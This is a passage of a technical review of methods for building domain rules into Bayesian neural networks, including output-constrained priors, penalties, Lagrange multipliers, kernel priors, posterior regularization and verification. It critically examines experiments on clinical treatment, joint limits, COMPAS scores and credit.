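Surprisingly, the ordinary network broke the rule slightly less often when trained without the low-pressure records than with them. This is probably because treatment already becomes more common as pressure falls towards 65, so a network can extend the trend below that point, while the deleted records include patients with low pressure who went untreated. In the 2020 experiment, the ordinary network had no such trend to extend and got 78% of the sampled points wrong. The two violation rates aren't directly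 comparable, because one was measured on held-out records and the other on sampled points. Still, the benefit of the prior seems to depend heavily on how well an ordinary network guesses in the region without training data.

In the run with the low-pressure records deleted, F1 rose from 0.725 to 0.736. Applying the formula for $TP$ to these scores and the accuracies implies that the constrained network recommended treatment in 4.6% more of the test records, and that staff had treated about half of those cases, so about half of the extra recommendations were correct according to the labels.

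### Joint limits and arm movement

The second 2019 experiment had numerical outputs and a forbidden region. Yang and colleagues used recordings of people reaching with the right hand to train networks to predict four shoulder angles 20 frames (a sixth of a second) ahead. The twelve inputs were the current angles, their velocities and their accelerations.

The researchers deliberately used little data, with five movements for training (243 moments) and five for testing (142 moments). A network with two layers of 100 units has about 11,800 weights for this task, or nearly 50 per training example. The researchers also added random errors of about 2 degrees to the test angles to imitate cheap wearable sensors.

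The rule forbids angles beyond the joint's limits. On the test data, the ordinary network assigned 18.4% of its predicted probability to forbidden angles, compared with less than 0.001% for the constrained network. This was the only one of the five experiments in which violations almost disappeared.

The predictions got much worse, though. Test error rose by two thirds, from 7.3 to 12.1 on the paper's scale. The log-likelihood of the test data, which measures how much probability a model assigned to what actually happened, fell from 101 to −684. Yang and colleagues describe predictive performance and held-out log-likelihood as "similar", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If the totals are sums over the 142 test moments and use natural logs, the fall is about 5.5 per moment, so the constrained network assigned the true positions a probability density about 250 times lower on average.

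Sensor noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the error on the training data also rose by about a third. One possible cause is the margin around a forbidden region, described in the previous section. With the 2019 formula and its usual settings, the penalty does not fall below 1 until an output is about 0.3 units inside the limit. If the angles were in radians, the prior would discourage the last 17 degrees of permitted movement at each end of the range. Rerunning the experiment with steeper slopes would test this guess.

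The choice of limits is a separate design flaw. Yang and colleagues cite published measurements of the shoulder's range, but they took the limits from the smallest and largest angles in all the recorded motions. Those recordings include the test movements, so the rule contained a little information about the answers, and no true angle, before the added noise, could break it.

In that situation, one could use the ordinary network and move any sampled prediction that passes a limit back to that limit, which would take much less computation. This removes every violation and never moves a prediction farther from the true angle, provided that angle lies within the limits. The 2019 paper does not compare its method with this one.

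### Risk scores and credit

COMPAS is a commercial program that some US courts have used to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In the 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict which defendants COMPAS rates as high-risk. The ordinary network predicted "high-risk" for 35.5% of Black defendants and 10.8% of other defendants. The rule, meant to remove the influence of race, required the predicted risk to match whether the defendant reoffended. With the rule, the rates were 33.5% and 30.6%.

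The gap between the rates at which Black and other defendants were classed as high-risk shrank from about 25 percentage points to 3. Nearly all of the change came from the constrained network classing almost three times as many of the other defendants as high-risk, while the rate for Black defendants fell by only 2 points. Whether this is fairer depends on what the rule was meant to achieve, and the defendants newly classed as high-risk would probably not consider it fairer.

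Accuracy fell from 0.837 to 0.708. Some drop is expected because the labels are COMPAS's own ratings, and a network that corrects a bias in them has to disagree with them. But this also means there is no measure of whether the new predictions are better.

A more basic problem is that the rule depends on whether the defendant later reoffends, which nobody knows when a court needs the prediction. A network can follow the rule exactly only if it receives the outcome as an input, which would make the prediction unnecessary. The rule also doesn't require equal high-risk rates for the two groups. If a network followed it perfectly, each group's high-risk rate would equal its reoffending rate, which may differ between groups. The experiment shows that a prior can make a network's predictions differ greatly from its labels, but a court could not use this rule.

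The credit experiment concerned young adults, whose short financial histories put them at a disadvantage with lenders. Yang and colleagues left them out of the training data and constrained the network to predict no financial distress for young adults, even those using most of their available credit. They measured the "effort of recourse", roughly how much less credit a young person would have to use to turn a bad prediction into a good one. It was 0.287 in the data, 0.419 for the ordinary network and 0.379 for the constrained one, so the constraint closed about 30% of the gap between the ordinary network and the data.

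Effort of recourse is an awkward measure for this rule. A network that fully satisfied the rule would never predict distress for a young person with heavy credit use, so there would be no bad prediction to reverse. An effort of 0.379 suggests that the constrained network still violated the rule for a fair number of people. Unlike the clinical rules, this one describes what a lender might want the model to do rather than a fact about borrowers, since some young people with heavy credit use do run into trouble.

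### The missing comparison

An ordinary BNN is the only kind of baseline in all five experiments. Comparing against it shows that the constrained prior has an effect, but not that the prior is a good place to put the rule, because a penalty in the training loss might have done as well with less work.

An even simpler way to enforce the clinical rules is a line of code that answers "treat" whenever a rule applies. It would have broken the rules at none of the 5,000 points, while the constrained network broke them at 680. A prior could still be useful if it gave better probabilities, or better predictions for patients just outside the region, but the clinical experiments did not measure either.

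Peer reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, raised some of this at the time. One reviewer of the 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues found the experiments "in general excellent" and the fairness example outstanding, but called the absence of other constraint-based methods "a major drawback". A second noted that the method is soft and cannot guarantee any chosen epsilon. A third wanted to see results for different levels of strictness. The meta-reviewer was still persuaded of the method's "novelty and utility", and the conference accepted the paper.

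The same choice of baseline is still common. In their 2026 work on linear equations, Marsh and colleagues compare their constrained network with a standard BNN. The constrained network had equally good coverage and slightly narrower uncertainty. Violations were much larger in the standard network, which could learn to obey the equations only from the data.

The small scale of the experiments also limits what one can conclude. The networks had around ten inputs each, and the largest whose size is given above, the 2019 clinical network, has roughly 43,000 weights. A few dozen sampled points may represent a constrained region tolerably well with eight or twelve inputs, but it is an open question whether they would for an image or a full medical record with thousands of inputs. The 2019 tables also give single numbers with no spread over repeated runs, so a difference as small as 0.132 against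 0.126 could easily be chance.

### Repetition and use since 2020

No independent group appears to have repeated any of the five experiments with the original prior, and there is no public sign that a hospital, court or lender has deployed it. Yang's group released code that, according to kandi's catalogue page *ocbnn-public*, covers the 2020 paper's other applications but omits intensive care for privacy reasons. The page lists 36 stars, 6 forks and no reported issues, which suggests that few outsiders have used the code. Sam and colleagues rebuilt the clinical task but did not include the prior from Yang's group in their comparison.

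The nearest thing to an outside test is a simulation by Huang and colleagues, who adapted the method as a benchmark for their own. The task was to fit a rising curve with one input from noisy training points that covered little more than half of the range. The fitted curve had to stay above zero, stay below a given upper bound, and never fall. They gave each of these three rules a weight in the prior, tried six combinations of weights, and counted violations at 200 test points. No network went below zero. The table gives the other results for three of the six combinations.

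| Network | Weights (lower bound, upper bound, never fall) | Points above the upper bound | Points where the curve falls | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BNN | none | 77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Adapted output-constrained prior | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 84 | 0.036 |
| Adapted output-constrained prior | 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 83 | 0.0083 |
| Adapted output-constrained prior | 1, 1, 8 | 67 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | set automatically | 0 | 0 | 0.0052 |

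None of the six combinations satisfied all three rules. With a low weight on the rule against falling, the upper bound pushed the curve so low that it sloped downward. With a high weight, the curve rose above the bound. Even so, the prior at its best setting gave an error about 28 times lower than the ordinary network's.

The benchmark was not a very demanding test of alternatives to Huang and colleagues' own method. They had to restate the rule against falling as a rule about the slope, which the original method does not support directly, and they replaced the soft indicator with a simpler penalty proportional to the violation. Their weights ran from 1 to 8, whereas Yang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10,000 for the arm movements. Many of the violations were also tiny. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, the average shortfall in slope was 0.0004.

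The automatic method met all three rules at once, so the rules don't contradict one another. Its final multipliers were about 4, 14 and 6. Huang and colleagues did not try this combination in the output-constrained prior, where much larger weights on all three rules might also have worked.

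## What other ways are there to build knowledge in during training?

Engineers usually build a rule into a network by adding a penalty to the training loss, without using a prior or posterior. A short derivation shows that the output-constrained prior is the same penalty in Bayesian form.

### The prior as a penalty

For a forbidden region, the negative logarithm of the constrained posterior is

$$-\log p_{\mathcal{C}}(w \mid D) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) \;+\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} c\big(x_t, f(x_t; w)\big) \;+\; \text{const}$$

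The sum over the $N$ records is the ordinary training loss, which is squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for classes. The sum of squared weights is weight decay, a standard term that keeps weights small. The sum with $\gamma$ penalizes violations at the sampled inputs. The most probable network under the constrained posterior therefore minimizes an ordinary loss with a penalty. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, give the more general result that minimizing a loss plus a regularizer is the same as maximizing a posterior.

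The match also holds for methods that fit a whole distribution over weights. In *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) subtract a penalty $\lambda R(w)$ from the standard Bayesian objective and point out that this amounts to replacing the prior $p(w)$ with $p(w)\exp\{-\lambda R(w)\}$. Huang and colleagues propose a method as an alternative to output-constrained priors. If the weights on the rules are fixed, the objective of its soft version has the same terms as Bayes by Backprop with a prior modified in this way.

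Most software instead averages the loss over the records and the penalty over the sampled points, then multiplies the average penalty by a weight $\lambda$. Dividing the formula above by $N$ gives $\lambda = \gamma T / N$. With 50 sampled points, 1,000 records and a $\gamma$ of 10,000, $\lambda$ is 500. If the team later collects 1,000 more records and leaves $\lambda$ at 500, it has in effect doubled $\gamma$.

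Penalty training returns one network, whose curve passes either above or below the forbidden box, and nothing in its output shows that the other side was possible. The full posterior is a spread of functions that can include both kinds of curve, so users can see from their disagreement that the data don't determine which side is right. However, sampling many networks takes more computation than training one.

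The uncertainty is also only as good as the approximation behind it. The Laplace approximation is one of the cheapest. It takes a network that has finished training, with weights $w^*$, and fits a bell curve around it:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(w^*,\, H^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the loss at $w^*$, so the bell curve is wide in directions where the loss is flat. Weber and colleagues tried 32 combinations of settings for this method on noisy samples from a sine wave. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distribution fits better, ranged from 0.45 to 4.36.

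A Laplace approximation handles a forbidden box badly. If the trained curve runs one unit above the box, the penalty there is nearly zero and flat, so the Hessian $H$ contains almost no information about the box. The fitted bell curve can then spread into the forbidden region.

### How strong should the penalty be?

A toy example shows the difficulty with a fixed weight. Suppose a record gives the output 2 at some input, while a rule caps the output there at 1. With squared error and a squared penalty, training minimizes

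$$(y-2)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\, y-1)^2$$

The minimum is at $y = 1 + 1/(1+\lambda)$. A weight of 9 gives 1.1 and a weight of 99 gives 1.01, but no finite weight gives 1. A penalty proportional to the violation itself, $\lambda \max(0, y-1)$, reaches 1 once $\lambda$ is at least 2, although in a real network nobody knows the required weight in advance.

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the training algorithm adjusts during training, raising it while a violation remains. In the example, the loss is $(y-2)^2 + \lambda(y-1)$, where $\lambda$ starts at 0 and increases by the remaining violation after each round. The output goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, approaching 1, while $\lambda$ approaches 2.

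A multiplier behaves differently from a prior when records contradict the rule. With ten records of 2 at the same input instead of one, the multiplier rises to 20 and the output still ends at 1. A prior has a fixed $\gamma$, so enough contrary records outweigh it. A multiplier therefore suits an expert who would keep the rule regardless of the records. By contrast, the 2026 network of Marsh and colleagues learns from the data how much to rely on each equation.

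Multipliers are meant to make the rule hold exactly, at least on the training inputs. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, tested this on a network that estimates the 3D positions of 17 body joints from a photograph. They used about 162,000 images and six symmetry rules, such as equal lengths for the left and right forearms. Penalties with the Adam optimizer gave the best results, although the researchers had expected hard constraints to do better. The hard-constraint methods were on average 10 to 100 times slower, and they did not satisfy the constraints exactly even on the training images.

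Márquez-Neila and colleagues attribute the algorithm's erratic behaviour to the steps it takes. At each step it replaces every curved constraint with a flat approximation and moves towards the point where the approximations meet. Two nearly identical constraints give nearly parallel planes, which meet very far away. Enforcing every rule on every image at once took too much computation, so each step used only a small subset and could undo what the previous one had done. The researchers reproduced the erratic behaviour in an artificial problem with 200 slightly incompatible constraints and a million variables.

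The finding is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns one way of searching for weights that satisfy a rule, and a projection layer avoids that search by correcting the model's output.

### Turning logic into a loss

Some rules combine several statements with "and", "or" and "if". To use such a rule as a penalty, one has to translate it into a number that is zero when the rule holds. A basic statement such as $v \le c$ becomes $\max(v-c, 0)$. For "A and B", one can add the two losses, and for "A or B", one can multiply them, since a product is zero if either factor is. DL2, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, works this way.

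"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its loss is the product of the loss for "not A" and the loss for B. A network can bring this product to zero by making B true, which is usually what the expert wants, or by making A false. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the second outcome shortcut satisfaction.

They demonstrate it on handwritten digits by removing the labels from every 6 in the training data and supplying a rule instead. Under this rule, an image is a 6 if the network classifies it as a 9 when it is turned upside down. A network that used the rule as intended could learn to recognize sixes without seeing a labelled one. The table gives results on the original test images and, in the last column, on digits from another collection.

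| Method | Sixes on which the rule held | Sixes recognized as 6 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0% | 89.4% | 75.4% |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 0% | 89.3% | 69.9% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 0% | 85.5% | 48.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.9% | 97.7% | 98.8% | 80.2% |

Networks trained with DL2 or with semantic loss, which also turns logic into a penalty, satisfied the rule on more than 90% of the sixes but recognized none of them. They had learned not to read an upside-down 6 as a 9. Judged by the violation rate alone, the training would have looked successful.

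Suppose a network is trained on the product of two losses, $u$ and $v$, and that training can change each one freely. Gradient descent on $uv$ lowers $u$ at a rate of $v$ and lowers $v$ at a rate of $u$, which keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant. The loss that starts smaller therefore reaches zero first, and gradient descent then stops lowering the other. In the digit task, 27.4% of the sixes satisfied "not a 9 upside down" without the rule, and none satisfied "is a 6". The labelled examples made the problem worse, because none of them was a 6 and each one trained the network to avoid that answer.

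Li and colleagues replace the product with a weighted sum of the two losses and let training adjust the weights gradually along with the network. They also set the strength of the whole penalty from an estimate of how much the violations vary, so nobody has to choose it by hand. The result in the table is impressive, but their theorems do not rule out shortcuts. A network that makes A false everywhere still has zero loss under the new translation, so the evidence that training avoids this is experimental.

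Penalties can also reduce accuracy. In one task, predicting shortest distances in a graph, DL2 raised the share of satisfied constraints from 43.9% to 65.3% but also raised the squared error from 8.90 to 14.21. Li and colleagues' method reached 69.0% with an error of 7.09, so even the best result left almost a third of the constraints unsatisfied.

The lactate rule is safe from shortcuts because its "if" part concerns the patient's blood, which the network cannot change. A shortcut becomes possible when the "if" part is itself a prediction. For example, a network could satisfy the rule "if you predict sepsis, recommend antibiotics" by never predicting sepsis. An output-constrained prior would not prevent this, since it would give that network a perfect score too.

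### Beliefs written as kernels

Gaussian processes let a user encode how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, by choosing a kernel $k(x, x')$. With the kernel $\exp\{-(x-x')^2\}$, outputs have a correlation of 0.99 at inputs 0.1 apart and 0.02 at inputs 2 apart, so smooth curves are more probable. With a periodic kernel, outputs at inputs exactly one period apart have a correlation of 1, so the curve must repeat.

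Lee and colleagues show how to use a kernel as a penalty. They evaluate the network at a fixed set of inputs, collect the outputs in a list $\mathbf{f}$, and compute

$$R(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{f}^{\top} K^{-1} \mathbf{f} + \text{const}$$

where $K$ is the table of kernel values for every pair of those inputs. Take two inputs 0.1 apart and the smooth kernel above. Outputs of 1 and 1 cost 0.5, while outputs of 1 and −1 cost about 100, because a smooth curve could hardly jump that far.

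The same arithmetic shows why a kernel can't describe the forbidden box between 1 and 2.5. Two outputs of 1.75, in the middle of the box, get a penalty of 1.5, while two outputs of 3, which are permitted, get 4.5. Whatever the kernel, the penalty has a single lowest point and rises in every direction from it. A user could move the lowest point up to 3.5 and narrow the distribution until less than 1% of it fell in the box. But that needs a standard deviation of about 0.43, so outputs below 1, which are also permitted, would be almost six standard deviations away.

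A kernel penalty and a box penalty work together because both are functions of the network's outputs at chosen inputs. A user who knows that a curve is smooth and avoids a box can add the two penalties together.

In 2019, Sun and colleagues introduced functional variational BNNs, which compare the distribution over functions that a network produces with a Gaussian process, instead of comparing distributions over weights. Lee and colleagues recount that Burt and colleagues then found that the KL divergence, the standard measure of difference between the two, is infinite. A network with 10,000 weights can produce only a 10,000-dimensional family of functions, and the kind of Gaussian process people want to use gives that family a probability of zero, much as a random point on a sheet of paper has no chance of landing exactly on a given line. Later methods change the measure or the prior. Lee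 and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only a finite set of inputs, where the penalty is always finite.

Noise contrastive priors, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, encode the belief that a network should be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. The method creates such inputs by adding noise to the training inputs, then trains the network to predict a wide distribution for them. This would help warn a doctor about unusual patients, but it does not exclude forbidden outputs, because a wide distribution covers them as well as permitted ones.

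Recent work has concentrated on making kernels easier to use with ordinary networks. Alberts and Bilionis turn a kernel into a density over weights:

$$\log p(w) = -\frac{1}{2} \sum_{n=1}^{K} \frac{\langle u_w, \phi_n \rangle^2}{\lambda_n} + \text{const}$$

Here $u_w$ is the function that the network computes, the $\phi_n$ are the waves that make up the kernel, and $\lambda_n$ is the variance the kernel gives to each wave. The bracket measures how much of a wave the function contains. For one common kernel, $\lambda_n = 1/(n^2\pi^2)$, so the penalty on the tenth wave is 100 times that on the first at the same amplitude. Squaring the variances raises that ratio to 10,000 and makes the curves smoother.

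A user can thus build a belief wave by wave, without writing down the kernel. The sampler moves slowly, though, and Alberts and Bilionis assume 1,000 to 10,000 steps per independent network when estimating the computation required. They also found the calculation unstable beyond roughly 100 waves for the squared exponential, perhaps the most widely used kernel.

*Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* describes an algorithm that keeps simple Gaussian priors on the weights. It adjusts the spreads of these priors and the shape of each unit's activation function until functions drawn from a network with one wide hidden layer resemble draws from the chosen Gaussian process. Adjusting the activation function alone was generally not enough. The laplax library of Weber and colleagues includes FSP-Laplace, a 2024 method that brings a Gaussian-process prior into the Laplace approximation,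 so users can switch from a smooth to a periodic prior by swapping the kernel. Weber and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of a single sine wave and report no score.

Lee and colleagues tested their approach on real data by predicting ten minutes of a ship's movement in New York harbour from the previous ten to twenty minutes. Their network described how the ship's position and speed change from moment to moment, and their kernel penalty favoured smooth changes.

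Over 40 test journeys, the average position error fell from 3.03 km with an ordinary weight prior to 2.66 km with the penalty, but the negative log-likelihood did not improve (18.90 without the penalty and 18.96 with it). The errors were still very large. The best network's average error after ten minutes was 3.82 km, while a ship moving at 10 knots covers about 3.1 km in that time, so predicting that such a ship had not moved would have been more accurate.

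Gaussian processes can also satisfy inequalities, usually by discarding the part of the distribution that violates them at a chosen set of inputs. This works well for bounds and for curves that must never fall, because the permitted functions form one connected region. A forbidden box splits the permitted functions into separate regions, so a sampler tends to stay on one side of the box, as it does with a neural network.

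### A prior from any loss

Sam and colleagues' two-stage method, Banana, fits a Gaussian prior to a rule loss. To keep the prior manageable, they let the weights vary together in only 10 to 30 directions, plus a small independent variation in each weight. For 24,000 weights, a full table of correlations would have 576 million entries, while 30 directions need 720,000 numbers.

Their appendix includes a comparison with penalties, which the experiments of Yang's group lacked. In the digit task, each image has a misleading patch in the background, and the rule is to ignore the background. AUROC measures how well a model ranks treated cases above untreated ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

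| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: rule loss | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no rule | 70.5% | 0.31 | 0.699 | 0.170 |
| One network, penalty | 79.0% | 0.13 | 0.699 | 0.168 |
| Several networks, penalty | 81.8% | 0.14 | 0.698 | 0.162 |
| Ordinary BNN | 76.4% | 1.06 | 0.698 | 0.162 |
| Banana | 78.2% | 0.44 | 0.698 | 0.162 |

On the digits, a plain penalty gave a much lower rule loss and slightly better accuracy than the prior. An ensemble of several networks, each trained separately with the penalty, was the most accurate and also provides a spread of predictions. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that direct penalties seem more effective at lowering the rule loss. They argue that the prior saves computation, because an ensemble must evaluate the rule while training every member, whereas Banana evaluates it once and can then draw as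 many networks as a user wants.

The prior did better on a double pendulum with friction, where the rule is that energy never increases. The rule loss fell from 0.032 with an ordinary BNN to 0.0025, lower than with either form of penalty, although the prediction error rose slightly. Sam and colleagues report that the penalized ensemble had an error nearly 600 times lower than a single penalized network. Averaging a handful of networks with independent errors would cut the error by a factor of two or three, so some other difference between the runs probably explains that figure.

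In the intensive care experiment, none of the methods made much difference. Banana's prior obeyed the rule almost perfectly before training, but afterwards its rule loss was about as high as the ordinary network's. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the rule's overlap with the labels and to the 2,000 labelled examples, which left little for the rule to add. That explains why the two trained networks have similar rule losses, but not why both losses are so far from zero. Other details in the paper suggest two reasons.

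The labels contradict the rule for many patients. The rule loss is how far the predicted probability of treatment falls below one, counted as zero for patients whom the rule does not cover. If networks drawn from the ordinary prior, whose rule loss was 0.287, give treatment an average probability of one half, the rule covers about 57% of the records. A loss of 0.162 after training then means that the networks give the covered patients an average treatment probability of about 0.72. Well-calibrated networks would give that average if staff had treated 72% of these patients. Sam and colleagues counted only vasopressors as treatment, so a patient who received fluid alone obeyed the doctor's rule but has the label "no treatment". Unlike Yang and colleagues, they do not describe removing the covered records, so the networks could learn from the contrary labels.

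The prior may also have had very little influence. The appendix lists a "prior weight" between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$ for this task. If that number multiplies the log-prior and the loss is averaged over 2,000 examples, the correct weight under Bayes' rule would be 1/2,000, or $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The prior would then have had at most 1/500 of its stated strength. Repeating the experiment with the prior at full strength and the covered records removed would show how much of the gap comes from the settings.

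### Constraints on the posterior itself

A prior that obeys a rule can lose it during training, so Huang and colleagues constrain the posterior directly, an approach known as posterior regularization. They look for the distribution $q(w)$ that best balances the prior and the data, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\,s(w)\,\big] \ge 0$$

where $s(w)$ scores how well a network obeys the rule, with higher scores being better. To solve this, they use an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier for each rule with a squared penalty. That answers their complaint that output-constrained priors give no guidance on weighting several rules, because the multipliers settle the weights during training. They also object that those priors mainly handle rules about whether an output lies in a region, and their own scores can include slopes and curvature.

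A constraint on an average is usually weak, since good networks can make up for bad ones. Suppose the score is the distance by which a curve clears the forbidden box, negative if the curve is inside, and the average score must be at least zero. If half the networks clear the box by 2 and half are inside it by 1, the average is 0.5 and the constraint holds, although half the networks break the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore cap the score at zero. The average can then reach zero only if every network scores exactly zero, apart from a set of probability zero.

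With an uncapped score, then, the constraint is not actually hard. A capped score has a different problem, which Huang and colleagues do not discuss. Bayes by Backprop, one of the algorithms they recommend, uses bell curves that give some probability to every range of weights, including those that break the rule. The average score therefore always stays slightly below zero, and the multipliers, which rise with every violation and never fall, would keep growing if training continued. Their simulation had no violations because the remaining probability was too small to appear in the test. Dropout, another algorithm they allow, randomly switches units on and off, so it mixes a finite number of networks, which could in principle all obey the rule.

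They also offer a graded version. If a forbidden output scores −1 and a permitted one scores 0, requiring an average score of at least $-\varepsilon$ limits the probability of a violation to $\varepsilon$. This resembles Yang and colleagues' definition but applies to predictions after training.

Anyone implementing the method should check the general formula for upper and lower bounds. As printed, the formula gives a score of zero only at the midpoint of the permitted range, so it penalizes nearly every permitted value. Adding half the width of the range inside the formula corrects this. The scores in the simulation do not have this problem.

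Huang and colleagues tried soft constraints on 7,542 aircraft landings in Atlanta, predicting the last 15 seconds before touchdown from the preceding 35. The rules were that altitude should fall over any three seconds and that position, altitude and speed should stay within plausible limits. Violations of the altitude rule dropped by about a third, from 675 to 454. Squared error fell by 6% over the whole sequence and by 22% at the landing point.

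With the rules, the spread among sampled networks at the landing point fell by about half, but the typical error fell by only 11%. The spread went from roughly a third of the typical error to a fifth, so someone who used it as a margin of safety would have been more overconfident with the rules than without them. However, a score for the full predicted distribution improved by 35%.

Their other case study concerned power from a solar plant in Arizona, with about 20,700 training samples. When a component of the power converter overheats, the plant reduces its output to protect the equipment, and the rule encoded this response. Squared error fell from 0.0018 to 0.0011 overall and by more than half in the peak hours around midday. Both networks had an overheating signal as an input, so the ordinary one could have learned the effect from the data but apparently did not do so well. Huang and colleagues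 do not report how often either network broke the rule, and they did not compare their method with a plain penalty or an output-constrained prior in either case study.

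## When does a low violation rate become a guarantee?

The methods described so far make violations rarer, but none proves that a violation can't happen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this about their output-constrained prior, and they call it "challenging" for the method to achieve an epsilon of exactly zero, which some applications need. A prior that gives every rule-breaking network a probability of zero would work in theory, but they expect it to make the fitting algorithms numerically unstable.

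### Where the prior falls short

The prior scores a network only at the sampled inputs. If the rule forbids outputs from 1 to 2.5 for inputs from −1 to 1, and the sampled inputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the curve $3 - \sin^2(2\pi x)$ equals 3 at all five and scores as well as a flat line at 3. Between those points the curve dips to 2, and it is in the forbidden region for half of the constrained inputs. The ordinary part of the prior makes the wavy curve less probable than the flat one but doesn't exclude it.

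Enough contrary patient records can outweigh the rule. In the 2020 clinical experiment, Yang and colleagues set the Dirichlet parameters to 40 for "treat" and 2 for "no treatment". If $p$ is the predicted probability of treatment at one sampled patient, the score is proportional to $p^{39}(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.975. Even a network that fits the prior perfectly therefore gives the forbidden answer a probability of 2.5%. If the data also include $n$ records of identical patients whom staff did not treat, and the network can set $p$ freely at that input, the best value of $p$ falls to $39/(40+n)$, which is below one half once $n$ reaches 39.

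The fitting software adds its own error because it only approximates the posterior. If the exact posterior spreads the output at some input evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, just above the box, a bell curve with the same mean and spread puts about 4% of its probability inside the box. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a few networks fitted by Stein variational gradient descent passed through a forbidden region. They attribute this to the term that pushes the particles apart.

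Gaussian output noise has a negligible effect when the curve is far from the forbidden box, but it matters when the permitted band is narrow. With the same noise level of 0.1 and a permitted band from 2.5 to 3, a network whose output is exactly at the centre still places about 1.2% of its predicted probability outside the band, and no choice of weights can lower that. If the output is 2.9, 16% falls outside.

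Averaging the outputs of networks that each satisfy a constraint can also violate it, because the mean of two permitted outputs can fall inside the forbidden region. This can happen in classification too. Suppose the classes are A, B and C, and C is forbidden. One network gives A 55% and C 45%, and another gives B 55% and C 45%. Each ranks a permitted class first, but their average gives C 45% and the others 27.5% each, so the averaged model predicts C.

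### Discarding the networks that fail

Yang and colleagues suggest rejection sampling as a remedy, which means drawing networks from the fitted posterior, testing each one against the rule, and discarding those that fail. They tested this in the simulation with the box from 1 to 2.5, using 100 networks of each kind. All 100 ordinary networks failed, compared with only 4% of the constrained ones, even when the constrained prior had used just five sampled inputs. They conclude that rejection is futile for an ordinary BNN but practical for a constrained one.

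"Futile" is too strong. If the networks were independent draws, 100 failures in a row would still be compatible with a pass rate of up to 3%, and drawing thousands of networks with ten hidden units takes little compute. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many inputs they tested each network on, and a network is more likely to pass a test with fewer inputs.

Rejection probably would not carry over to intensive care, where the constrained model broke a rule at 13.6% of 5,000 sampled points. Individual networks that obey the rules at all 5,000 may be very rare, so rejection could discard nearly every network. Yang and colleagues do not report trying it on the clinical data.

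Discarding whole networks also solves only part of the problem. The remaining networks satisfied the constraint at the tested inputs but may violate it elsewhere, and their average can still fall in the forbidden region. Yang and colleagues define a stricter target, in which the forbidden part of the predicted distribution is removed at each input and the rest is rescaled. One way to do this is to draw an output, including noise, and redraw whenever it is forbidden. This works at any input because it checks the actual output to be used. But it only filters the model's outputs, and the underlying networks may violate the constraint as much as before.

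### What 5,000 clean checks prove

If a share $v$ of the constrained inputs leads to violations, then $n$ independent random checks all come out clean with probability $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 5,000 checks find no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.06%. The model could still break the rule up to 600 times in a million predictions on inputs drawn the same way.

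The bound gives no information about the worst input, and with several inputs, a failure region can span much of each input's range and still have a volume below the bound. The clinical task has eight measurements. If a network fails whenever each of the eight lies within some stretch covering 39% of its range, the failure region takes up only $0.39^8$, or about 0.05%, of the space, and 5,000 uniform checks would miss it about 7% of the time.

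The checks must also be fresh, meaning they weren't already used to choose the network. If someone tests 100 networks and keeps the ones that pass, some may have passed by luck. For the bound on the violation rate to hold for all 100 at once with 95% confidence, it has to rise to about 0.15%.

A network can obey a rule on nearly all the data and still break it on inputs close to that data. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, trained networks to sort 793 songs into five genres, with penalties for breaking the rule that a song by the Beatles must be classified as rock or pop. The networks obeyed the rule on 99.97% of the songs. They then used a verification program to look for a counterexample near each song, changing each feature by at most a tenth of its range. They found one near 29% of the songs with one penalty and near 42% with another. Some of these counterexamples may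 describe songs that could not exist, so the percentages don't predict how often a user would see a violation.

### Proving that a network obeys

Formal verification tries to prove that a network obeys a rule on every input in a stated set. A verifier searches the set for an input whose output lies in the forbidden region, and either finds one or proves that none exists. A forbidden region is therefore already in the form a verifier needs. For the lactate rule, the user would enter the ranges of the eight measurements, and the verifier would search for a patient within them whose "no treatment" score is at least as high as the "treat" score.

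A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the proof works:

$$h_1 = \max(x, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(-x, 0), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$$

For inputs $x$ from −1 to 1, outputs from 1 to 2.5 are forbidden. The network's output never exceeds 0.5 on these inputs, so it satisfies the constraint. The task is to prove this without testing every $x$.

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper bound through each layer. If the inputs to a unit lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, its output is at least

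$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{j:\,w_j \ge 0} w_j l_j + \sum_{j:\,w_j < 0} w_j u_j\Big)$$

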